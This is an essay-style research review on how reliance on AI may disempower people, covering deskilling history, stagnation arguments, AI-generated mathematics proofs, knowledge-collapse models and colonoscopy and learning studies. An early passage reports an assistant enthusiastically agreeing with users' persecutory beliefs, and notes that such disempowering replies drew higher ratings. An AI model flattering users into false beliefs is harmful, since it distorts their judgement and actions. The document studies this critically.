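A person can also lose a skill without losing power, as when someone who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needed that skill to perceive the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on it. Someone who can no longer tell whether a friend is angry without asking a chatbot to interpret the friend's messages would probably count as disempowered.

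The GPS example is convincing as long as the signal is available and accurate. But until 2000 the United States government deliberately made the civilian signal less precise. A sailor with no other way to find her position depends on whoever runs the satellites, even if they treat her well. Bales's definition of power over people would cover some cases like this, because it includes control that nobody has yet used. The sailor may therefore have given someone power over her without being situationally disempowered on any particular voyage.

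Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations between users and Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025 to find out how common situational disempowerment might be. One AI model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest on a four-level scale, from none to severe, for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

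The most common kind of severe potential, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. In a typical case, the assistant enthusiastically agreed with a user who believed that colleagues or government agents were persecuting them. Milder cases were more common, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

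In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs also gave above-average ratings. But users who had acted on the assistant's words against their own values gave ratings well below average, often because they regretted what they had done. Some, for example, had sent a message that the assistant wrote and later felt that "it wasn't me". A company that trains its assistant to earn good ratings might therefore encourage some kinds of disempowerment by accident.

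These figures call for caution because they mostly measure what a conversation could do to someone. Sharma and colleagues could not observe users' real values, and they looked at conversations one at a time, so they would have missed anyone who followed bad advice and never mentioned it again. They found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations and their actions in 0.018%, and they think both figures are probably underestimates. The rating model was usually within one level of human raters on a four-level scale, so it could still confuse moderate with severe. The data also come from a single company's assistant. Only some users give approval ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a less disempowering reply.

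The study does not measure whether anyone lost a skill, and it provides little evidence about gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without situational disempowerment. For example, a man might understand exactly how a machine replaced him, resent it and vote for a party that promises change. His beliefs are accurate and his actions fit his values, so he is not situationally disempowered, but he has still lost his power if neither his work nor his vote makes any difference.

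### What simpler jobs did to workers

Braverman (1974), in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, makes the best-known case for linking the loss of skills to the loss of power. He argues that employers redesigned jobs to need less skill, partly to gain control over their workers.

His central figure is Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who developed "scientific management" from the 1880s. Taylor's workers knew better than their managers how fast they could work. They were paid a fixed rate per piece and expected their employer to cut it if they sped up, so they deliberately worked slowly and hid how fast they could go. Taylor admitted he would have done the same in their place.

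Chapters reprinted as *The Degradation of Work in the Twentieth Century* describe Taylor's solution. Managers gathered workers' accumulated knowledge and turned it into rules. They moved planning into a separate office, then gave each worker detailed instructions on what to do, how to do it and how long to take. Workers could no longer slow production by keeping their methods secret, because managers now knew them too.

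Simpler jobs also made workers cheaper, as the mathematician Charles Babbage had explained in 1832. If one person makes a whole pin, the owner has to pay for someone skilled enough to do the hardest step. Suppose a batch takes ten hours, of which only two require a craftsman at £30 an hour. A craftsman who does everything costs £300. Hiring someone else at £12 an hour for the other eight hours reduces the total to £156. The craftsman now has a fifth of the work, and the person doing the rest is easy to replace.

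This is good reason to think that redesigning a job can weaken a worker's bargaining position. The craftsman is as good at making pins as before, but he has lost leverage because the owner needs less of his skill. Gradual disempowerment involves much the same mechanism. An important difference is that Taylor's factories still needed human labor, so workers could stop production by walking out.

Braverman also describes how, as production became more scientific, workers who had no part in the science found it harder to understand the processes they worked in. That would make it harder for them to argue when a manager set an unreasonable pace. Here lost competence does seem to contribute to lost power, along with the owner's reduced need for skill.

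According to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025), Braverman thought it too simple to claim that capitalism makes work steadily simpler, though people often reduce his argument to that. Evidence from the United States counts heavily against the claim. Adler's *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production* (2004) reports that between 1900 and 2000, the share of American workers in professional and technical jobs rose from 4% to 16%, while the share working as machine operatives and labourers outside farming fell from 26% to 12%. Studies that measured skill more directly mostly found a modest rise overall.

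Braverman had anticipated such evidence. He argued that official categories left out farmers' practical skills and classed factory workers as semi-skilled just because they used machines. He also gave little weight to the growth of schooling, since many workers never used their education in their jobs. Adler sees some truth in these objections but doubts that they explain the whole trend. The share of American 17-year-olds who had finished high school rose from 6% in 1900 to more than 80% by the end of the century, and employers still paid more for educated workers, which is hard to explain if they had no use for the extra education.

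A rise in average skill does not show that the workers in Taylor's factories kept their leverage, because some occupations can lose skill while new ones raise the average. Adler agrees that researchers have documented many such losses. A more direct objection is that workers with simpler jobs sometimes gained power in other ways. Taylor's methods disrupted the old craft unions, but they also helped workers organise across whole industries. His time studies gave workers figures they could use against management in negotiations, and his system reduced the arbitrary power of foremen.

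Power can also affect skill, because workers who organise can force employers to design more skilled jobs. *Marx, Machines, and Skill* describes critics who argued that market conditions and the local balance of power could weaken any trend towards deskilling. *Continuity and Change in Labor Process Analysis* reports that Braverman was commonly criticised for underplaying workers' potential to resist.

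Workers can have power without having skills that are hard to learn. Most people could learn to collect refuse fairly quickly, but a city soon suffers when its refuse collectors go on strike. They have leverage because the city needs them and they act together. Skill can also give workers leverage by making them harder to replace.

The historical record is therefore somewhat reassuring about deskilling but much less so about gradual disempowerment. Adler concludes that skills rose mainly because industry needed skilled labour, whereas Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if industry stopped needing labour of any kind.

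### Would people let it happen?

Many people would presumably fight back if AI threatened to take away their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual disempowerment scenarios leave out this resistance. They describe positive feedback, in which one loss of influence leads to another, but no negative feedback, in which a loss provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it. The society they depict therefore slides towards catastrophe without much opposition.

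Workers have often opposed technology that threatened their jobs. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand limits on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that the people AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. People whose livelihoods depend on AI could oppose them, and the two groups might come into serious conflict.

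This reaction might begin before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in social life that people cause because they expect extremely advanced AI. Their response could speed up AI development, restrict it or stop it. It would probably vary between countries, since the United States, China and the European Union have different laws and institutions. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would happen the same way everywhere.

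Kulveit and colleagues had already considered whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because pressure in one part of society can weaken resistance in another. If voters want a law that reserves certain jobs for humans, companies that profit from AI can lobby against it and pay for campaigns to change public opinion, much as the tobacco industry did to protect cigarettes. If the companies succeed, they make more money, which they can spend on the next campaign. A country that passes the law anyway may fall behind its rivals. AI surveillance could also help governments stop protests before they grow.

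Kulveit and colleagues explain how resistance could fail, but they do not show that it would. They also say that the links between economies, states and cultures do not favour human values. By the same reasoning, those links need not favour the companies either. A strike can change public opinion, which can change the law, which can make the next strike easier. To show that resistance would fail, they need to show that the incentives to adopt AI would be stronger than people's reasons to oppose it. They give plausible grounds for expecting strong incentives, but they do not compare them with those reasons.

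Resistance may have a better chance of working early than late. The striking screenwriters won some limits on AI in their contract because the studios still needed their scripts. If AI systems could write equally good scripts, the same strike would do less damage. The ratings Sharma and colleagues collected suggest that people do not always object to disempowerment while it is happening, though someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot may still be furious about losing a job to one.

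Jedlička accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts it, and that a government that suppressed the unrest might end up stronger. If the unrest came late enough, the people involved might have little left to withhold.

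## The view that stalled progress is the danger

Nick Bostrom and the philosopher William MacAskill both think a society could keep its skills and power and still be in danger if it stopped making progress. Bostrom is concerned with what humanity would miss if progress stopped for good, while MacAskill worries about what could happen to people during a long halt, even if progress eventually resumed.

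### What a permanent halt would cost

Bostrom (2013) divides existential catastrophes into four classes. Humanity might go extinct. It might survive but never reach technological maturity, which is permanent stagnation. It might reach maturity in a badly flawed form, for example if machines without consciousness replaced people. Or it might reach maturity with good prospects and then ruin them. A civilization could therefore reach the highest feasible level of technology and still have a terrible future.

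The three forms of permanent stagnation differ in how much ability people lose.

| Form | What happens | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecovered collapse | Civilization loses much of its technology and never regains it | Much of what they could once do |
| Recurrent collapse | Civilization collapses and recovers again and again, without reaching maturity | Much of what they could do, after each collapse |
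| Plateauing | Progress levels off for good, short of maturity | Possibly nothing |

A plateau could even be pleasant. Suppose ten billion people lived as comfortably as Danes do now, for a million years. On Bostrom's definition this would still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could have achieved far more, such as much longer lives or settlements around other stars.

Someone who cares only about how well actual people live may not see stalled progress as a tragedy. In 2022, MacAskill discussed with 80,000 Hours a similar doubt, that nothing is morally lost if future people never exist. He found this intuitive but thought it was mistaken. He argued that if it is bad to create a life of intense suffering, it should be good to create a wonderful one.

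By Bostrom's reckoning, a temporary halt is much less serious than a permanent one. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By this measure, a century without progress would do little harm unless it made extinction more likely.

### Why a temporary halt could be dangerous

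MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that stalled progress would be dangerous. He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope. If she stays where she is, she will tire and fall, so her best hope is to reach the top.

A civilization might stop progressing at a dangerous point, after learning to make dangerous viruses but before learning to block them. MacAskill described to 80,000 Hours lamps, then at an early stage of development, that might sterilise the air in a room with a narrow band of ultraviolet light. If progress had stopped that year, people would still have known how to alter viruses but would never have had the lamps.

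The longer people are exposed to a danger, the more likely it is to harm them. A yearly risk of 0.1% amounts to about 10% over a century and about 63% over 1,000 years.

These figures assume that the yearly risk never changes. But a society without new technology could still sign treaties, inspect laboratories and rehearse for emergencies. If such measures reduced the yearly risk by 1% each year, the total risk would barely grow after the first few centuries.

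| Length of the halt | Risk stays at 0.1% a year | Risk starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 1% each year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10% | 6% |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 years | Over 99.9% | 10% |

MacAskill's argument therefore needs institutions to stagnate along with technology, or at least to improve too slowly. That could easily happen, since treaties lapse and people grow careless. But the claim that institutions will stagnate is separate from the claim that invention will slow down.

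In the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill says that the risk from a halt would be "purely additive", because people would still have to face the dangers of future technologies afterwards. If those later dangers carried a 20% chance of disaster, a thousand-year halt with a 0.1% risk of disaster each year would raise the total risk from 20% to about 71%.

A halt might also reduce the later danger by giving people time to prepare. With the same figures, a hundred-year halt would make humanity safer overall if it cut that danger from 20% to less than about 12%. A thousand-year halt would not make humanity safer even if it removed the later danger entirely, because the halt itself is riskier than the technologies it postpones.

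MacAskill's argument also depends on technological progress eventually leading to safety. If each new technology brings a danger as bad as the last, faster progress does not lead to safety, and a halt is less harmful than he supposes.

### Why progress might slow

Economists have found that steady progress takes more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split economic growth into two parts:

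$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing at 2% a year forever. Bloom and colleagues tested whether it was constant in several industries and found that it wasn't in any of them. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

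In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues (2017) reported that research productivity had fallen by about 6.8% a year for chips and 5% a year for the yields of crops such as corn and wheat. For the whole American economy, they estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the pay of highly educated workers. The estimated number of researchers had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had fallen by a little under half. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

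A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as normal. Chips became about 32 million times denser over 25 doublings, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first. Needing more people to achieve this is hardly surprising. Bloom and colleagues partly accept the point, since they count ideas as percentage improvements and say their paper's title might have been more accurate as "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

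The finding does not show that researchers have become less able. Each of today's chip researchers adds well over a million times as much density as one did in the early 1970s, but the problems have become harder. A country of competent people can stagnate in the same way. It could train better engineers every decade and still see growth fade because the remaining problems were harder.

Skill may also take longer to acquire as knowledge accumulates. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were filing their first patents at older ages and working in larger teams. Jones argues that people have to learn more before they can add anything new.

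Until now, growing numbers of researchers have made up for falling productivity, but they may not be able to do so forever. MacAskill's notes estimate that each doubling of technology takes about four times as much research effort as the one before. Economists can express this in a simple model:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha N A^{-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, $\dot A/A$ is its growth rate, *N* is the number of researchers, α is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. MacAskill's estimate corresponds to β = 2. If technology is improving by 2% a year when the number of researchers stops growing, its next three doublings take 75, 300 and 1,200 years.

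The outlook is worse if the number of researchers falls. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, studied this possibility in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2020). If researchers are a fixed share of a population that shrinks at a rate η, and technology is initially growing at a rate $g_0$, the model gives a ceiling that technology can approach but never pass:

$$\frac{A_{\text{ceiling}}}{A_{\text{today}}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta g_0}{\eta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

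With β = 2, initial growth of 2% and a population that shrinks by 1% a year, the ceiling is about 2.2 times today's level. The formula leaves out the possibility that a small population also forgets techniques it already has.

Populations may well shrink. In his notes, MacAskill cites a University of Washington projection that world population will peak soon after mid-century and fall substantially by 2100, though the United Nations forecast in 2019 that it would still be growing slowly in 2100. MacAskill compares a future with a shrinking population to a world whose only new technologies came from Switzerland.

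The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) criticises this use of the model in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, pointing out that MacAskill does not consider educating much more of the world to Swiss standards. If that increased the number of researchers tenfold, the ceiling in the example would rise from 2.2 to 6.4 times today's level. There would still be a ceiling, but people would have much longer to find a way past it.

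Schliesser also doubts that a model of past growth can predict the distant future, because the next great leap in productivity may have different causes from the last. Jones himself wrote that "the results in this paper are not a forecast" and listed several ways they could turn out wrong. New discoveries might end mortality, groups with high birth rates might become a larger share of the population, or AI might produce enough ideas to keep growth going with fewer people.

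### What AI changes in these forecasts

In the model, *N* can count people or machines that do the same work. With β = 2, growth of 2% a year requires research effort to grow by about 4% a year. Suppose AI does a tenth of all research and its contribution grows by 50% a year, while the human contribution shrinks by 1% a year. Total effort then grows by about 4% in the first year and faster after that as AI's share increases, so falling birth rates would no longer limit progress.

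In 2022, MacAskill acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that if AI took over research, the equivalent of thousands of years of technological progress might happen within a lifetime. In his notes, he put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a very wide range of tasks) at perhaps 10% by 2036 and 50% by 2050. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years.

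By September 2026, AI could solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. This counts heavily against any forecast in which only people can extend knowledge, and so against the Swiss comparison. It is weaker evidence about growth as a whole. A mathematician can check a proof at a desk, but someone who designs a cancer drug has to wait to see whether patients survive. If trials, factories and permits take as long as before, having a thousand times as many ideas would make medicine advance much less than a thousand times faster.

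AI could also bring progress to a halt. MacAskill argues in his notes that people who had artificial general intelligence would not be stagnating, but he also says that it could make a society's values permanent. These claims are in tension, because a government that used AI to enforce its values forever might ban research to avoid the disruption it causes. Without such AI, MacAskill expects cultures to keep changing until one of them restarts growth, so the halts he has in mind would be long but not permanent, unlike the stagnation Bostrom describes.

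### Proofs without understanding

Even if machines keep knowledge growing, people may understand less and less of it. Mathematicians began to argue publicly about this in 2026. In September, a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a protest (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*).

Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted their declaration as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). It accepts that AI can solve major problems but argues that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, understanding. A famous problem used to be a good test because nobody could solve it without new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until it could appear in a textbook.

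AI can now supply the solution without the rest of the process. The medallists complain that companies rush to announce results without isolating the new methods or properly citing earlier work. They fear that ideas no mathematician develops will never become part of the field. They also worry about students. Supervisors often choose a problem for the skill it teaches, and a student who gets the answer from a machine may never acquire that skill. Tsim and colleagues describe this never-skilling in medicine.

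Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects mathematicians to interpret AI proofs collectively too.

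The comparison is partly fair, but people wrote those thousands of pages, so each part was once understood by someone. An AI may produce a proof that no one yet understands. Mathematicians can still work through it afterwards, and some are doing so. In *No. 031*, a newsletter on how AI affects science, Torres (2026) describes a shared online project in which specialists annotate and revise the proofs that OpenAI released in October, adding missing citations and clarifying steps.

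This work takes time, and the proofs may arrive faster than people can absorb them. Suppose mathematicians understand all of the 100 most important results in a field. Ten years later there are 400 such results, and mathematicians understand 160 of them. They understand more than before, but their share of the important results has fallen from 100% to 40%. In the same way, engineers can fall behind a machine at balancing a grid without getting worse at it themselves.

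The events of 2026 show that progress no longer has to wait for human understanding, but not that mathematicians have become less able. The declaration is a warning from experts, with no measurements of skill. Counting the papers that mention AI can show how many people use it and admit it, but not whether they would now struggle without it. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, describes one such count, made by checking every new paper in two branches of mathematics over five days in September for a statement about AI.

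Such statements can also describe very different uses of AI in the same words. Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, describes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) how he asks AI for references, counterexamples and proofs. When one model produces a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find mistakes in it, then reads it critically himself. Someone who works like this may get plenty of practice at judging proofs, while someone who pastes in an answer gets none.

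To find out whether ability is declining, researchers would have to test how well mathematicians work without AI over several years and compare them with similar people who used it less. They would also need to decide which ability matters. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) for preserving people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not for keeping problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. On that view, mathematicians could get worse at finding proofs without losing what matters most, as long as they could still follow and question machines' proofs.

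### When people stop adding to what everyone knows

So far, stagnation and lost understanding have been separate problems. Two economic models connect them by describing how reliance on AI could shrink the knowledge people share.

Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) starts from the worry that AI gives people common views and leaves out unusual ones. Its model represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. People can pay full price to learn from the whole curve, or pay less for an AI system that draws only on the middle. They estimate which option is better value from what others have gained. Public knowledge consists of what people have recently learned.

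In Peterson's main simulation, making the AI option 20% cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as with no discount. The cheaper option appeals to each person, but when enough people choose it, rare ideas drop out of circulation. Later learners then have less reason to suspect that anything is missing. The damage is smaller if people quickly notice that rare ideas are worth paying for.

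The main objection is that Peterson assumes the narrowing from the start. If AI gave people obscure ideas as readily as common ones, making AI cheaper would spread knowledge. A system that solves a previously unsolved problem is clearly doing more than repeating common views, but it might still give a thousand history students the same three causes of the First World War. The assumption may therefore hold for only some uses.

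Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar do not need that assumption in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), because the AI's advice in their model can be excellent. A good decision requires both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. When people make an effort to learn about their own situation, they also add a little to this shared knowledge.

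Suppose a farmer's wheat is failing. If she investigates, she may save her crop and help other farmers by discovering something about a fungus. If an AI system tells her what to spray, she saves the crop with no effort, but other farmers learn nothing. She has no reason to count their loss when she decides whether to investigate.

Better advice therefore improves today's decisions but reduces the effort that maintains general knowledge. If the advice is accurate enough, and people readily cut back their effort in response, general knowledge can eventually disappear. Because good decisions need both kinds of knowledge, people can end up worse off with more accurate advice than with less. In the model, better ways of pooling what people discover always help, and they make this collapse less likely.

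This proves that collapse is possible under the model's assumptions, but it doesn't show whether any real society is close to it. The proof also depends on people being the source of general knowledge. If the AI system can study the fungus on its own, using reports from a million farms, the farmers may lose the skill of investigating it, but farming would not stagnate because knowledge of wheat disease would keep improving.

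Even then, the system might depend on people in less obvious ways, such as to notice that a leaf looks odd and think it worth reporting. The Fields medallists say something similar about mathematics, that AI's ideas need willing mathematicians to develop them. If they are right, a field that stopped training mathematicians would eventually slow down, however many theorems its machines could prove. If AI can also develop those ideas, the theorems and textbooks could both keep improving even after people had stopped reading them.

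## Whether individual skill decay adds up to a loss of collective competence

A society's collective competence depends partly on its members' skills, but a society can keep a skill that many of its members have lost. It can also lose a skill without anyone who has it getting worse. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether people who use AI lose skills, and the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy.

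### Finding growths with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can analyze the camera's video and mark anything suspicious on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

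Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The tool was switched on only on certain dates, so doctors still did many examinations without it. In the three months before the tool arrived, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did unaided (22.4%). If the fall is genuine, then for every 1,000 patients they examined without the tool, doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer than before.

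Critics doubt that AI caused the fall. The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the two groups probably differed in other ways too. Zhou also notes that only nineteen doctors took part and that nobody reported how long they spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find.

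The doctors were also busier. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme that January, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Hurried doctors may miss more, and patients from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients.

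Two other measures did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination went from 0.54 to 0.43, and the average number of advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The first measure supports their view only weakly, because it fell by a fifth, about the same proportion as the detection rate. The study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of that drop. The steady figure for advanced adenomas is better evidence that doctors still found the growths that mattered most, though it rests on few cases.

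Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They averaged almost 28 years' experience and did only about a fifth fewer unaided examinations than before, so they can hardly have been out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and less focused when the tool was off. A doctor who could find the adenomas if she concentrated still has the skill. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose a kinder reading, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does one part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as getting a clear view of the whole bowel. Budzyń and colleagues replied to these and other critics that they had meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle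 the matter.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting harm in a later trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed thirteen Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

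| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while the tool was on. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the tool was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced, and the data are compatible with values from 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding Polish figure was 0.69, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different things.

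Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less watchful while they are used to having help, then recover once it is gone. This would fit both results, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Such a lapse would be a serious problem for a clinic whose AI system suddenly fails, but not a permanent loss of competence.

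### Learning with the AI switched on

The Polish and Norwegian doctors already knew how to do a colonoscopy, so these studies mostly concern decay. To detect never-skilling, researchers have to compare people who learn a skill with AI to people who learn it without AI. They can randomise who uses AI, so the evidence on learning is stronger than the evidence on decay.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one such experiment, with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised problems on it, and then they took an exam with no help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, and others also had a chatbot based on GPT-4. A third group had a version of the chatbot that was given the teachers' solutions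 and offered hints instead of answers.

Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those with only books, but 17% worse on the exam, averaging about 27 out of 100 compared with 32. Students with the hint-giving version did 127% better in practice and about the same on the exam.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examines why the plain chatbot did harm. Although the chatbot answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time, the evidence pointed more to students asking for the answer and skipping the thinking than to their learning its mistakes. If that is right, a more accurate chatbot would not remove the problem, and might make it worse by giving students less reason to check. Students who used the plain chatbot also did not believe they had learned less.

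Adults with years of experience can fail to learn in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Afterwards everyone took a 27-point quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant scored about four points lower and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

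How much people learned seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may have both asked better questions and learned more. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents that write code without anyone having to think up a question.

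Both experiments show that people can complete practice tasks without getting the benefit of practice. But they tested people within about an hour or two, so those who did badly may still learn the skill later. It may also be hard to keep people from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who had agreed to work without AI used it anyway.

Decay and never-skilling have different consequences for a society. When the skills of existing staff decay, a hospital can respond by making them practise. But if the people who will replace them never learn those skills, and this continues for long enough, nobody will be left who can run the practice sessions.

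### Why individual losses may not add up

Societies have never needed everyone to have every skill. Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers who can balance a power grid by hand and would need 100 of them in an emergency. If 800 lose the skill, the average engineer will be far worse at the task, but the country will still have twice as many capable people as it needs. A study that measured only the average would greatly overstate the danger.

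Some reserves exist by accident. Zhou's clinic at Stanford tried an AI tool for three months and found no significant difference in how many adenomas its doctors detected, so it stopped using the tool and those doctors still work without it. A health service could also create a reserve on purpose. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate checks of how well staff perform with and without it.

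Sharing skills out among specialists works well when machines fail separately and much less well when they all fail at once, because the reserve of specialists may then be too small. Two hundred engineers can cover for a fault in one region, but if every region uses the same software and a bad update disables all of it, the country may need 900 that evening.

People can also perform better with a tool than they did without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial in which almost 106,000 women had breast scans. Radiologists with AI support found cancer in 6.4 women per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for the usual method of two radiologists reading each scan. They also had 44% less reading to do. Patients might well accept a small decline in radiologists' unaided skill in return for these results. But in another trial in the review, doctors who could consult GPT-4 about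 difficult cases scored only two points higher than doctors who could not (76% compared with 74%), even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Earlier tools did less damage than people feared. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. The calculator reviews are more useful evidence. Failing memory may lead older people to stop using computers, so the second finding does not show that computers protect against cognitive impairment.

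Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) write in *Position* that tools such as writing and arithmetic often led people to reorganise their mental work and specialise in new parts of it. They doubt that generative AI will fit this pattern so easily, because it also produces explanations, weighs alternatives and recommends what to do. For example, a pupil using a calculator still has to decide which numbers to multiply, but can give a chatbot a photo of the whole problem. This difference is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the calculator studies, but it is not yet evidence that generative AI's effects will be different.

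Good results from people working with AI don't prove that those people would do well without it. The Swedish radiologists know how to read a scan, so they can tell when the AI system is wrong. But if they have 44% less reading to do, the service may decide to train fewer radiologists.

### A profession that shrinks without getting worse

Consider a profession with 1,000 specialists, of whom 4% retire or leave each year. It needs 40 new entrants a year to stay the same size. Suppose that only 10 now join. If *S* is the number of specialists and *t* is the number of years since the change, then

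$$\frac{dS}{dt} = 10 - 0.04S \qquad\text{and so}\qquad S(t) = 250 + 750e^{-0.04t}$$

The number of specialists halves in about 27 years, then falls more and more slowly towards 250, where the 4% who leave equal the 10 who join.

| Years after the change | 40 entrants a year | 10 entrants a year | No entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 753 | 670 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 526 | 368 |
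| 50 | 1,000 | 352 | 135 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 264 | 18 |

In this example, the profession loses three-quarters of its people only because fewer join. Nobody forgets anything, and each new entrant is as good as the last.

The formula assumes that newcomers are as likely to leave as veterans. If everyone works for exactly 25 years instead, the profession shrinks by 30 people a year and reaches 250 after 25 years. Fifteen years in, it has 550 members, most of whom joined before the cut, so their average experience has risen from 12.5 years to almost 17. Someone who tested the specialists that year might find them more skilled, on average, than before the cut.

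Never-skilling can produce the same decline while the number of people in the job stays at 1,000. Suppose 40 graduates still join each year, but 30 of them have relied on AI throughout their training and cannot do the work alone. *S* counts only the people who can, so it follows the same curve down to 250.

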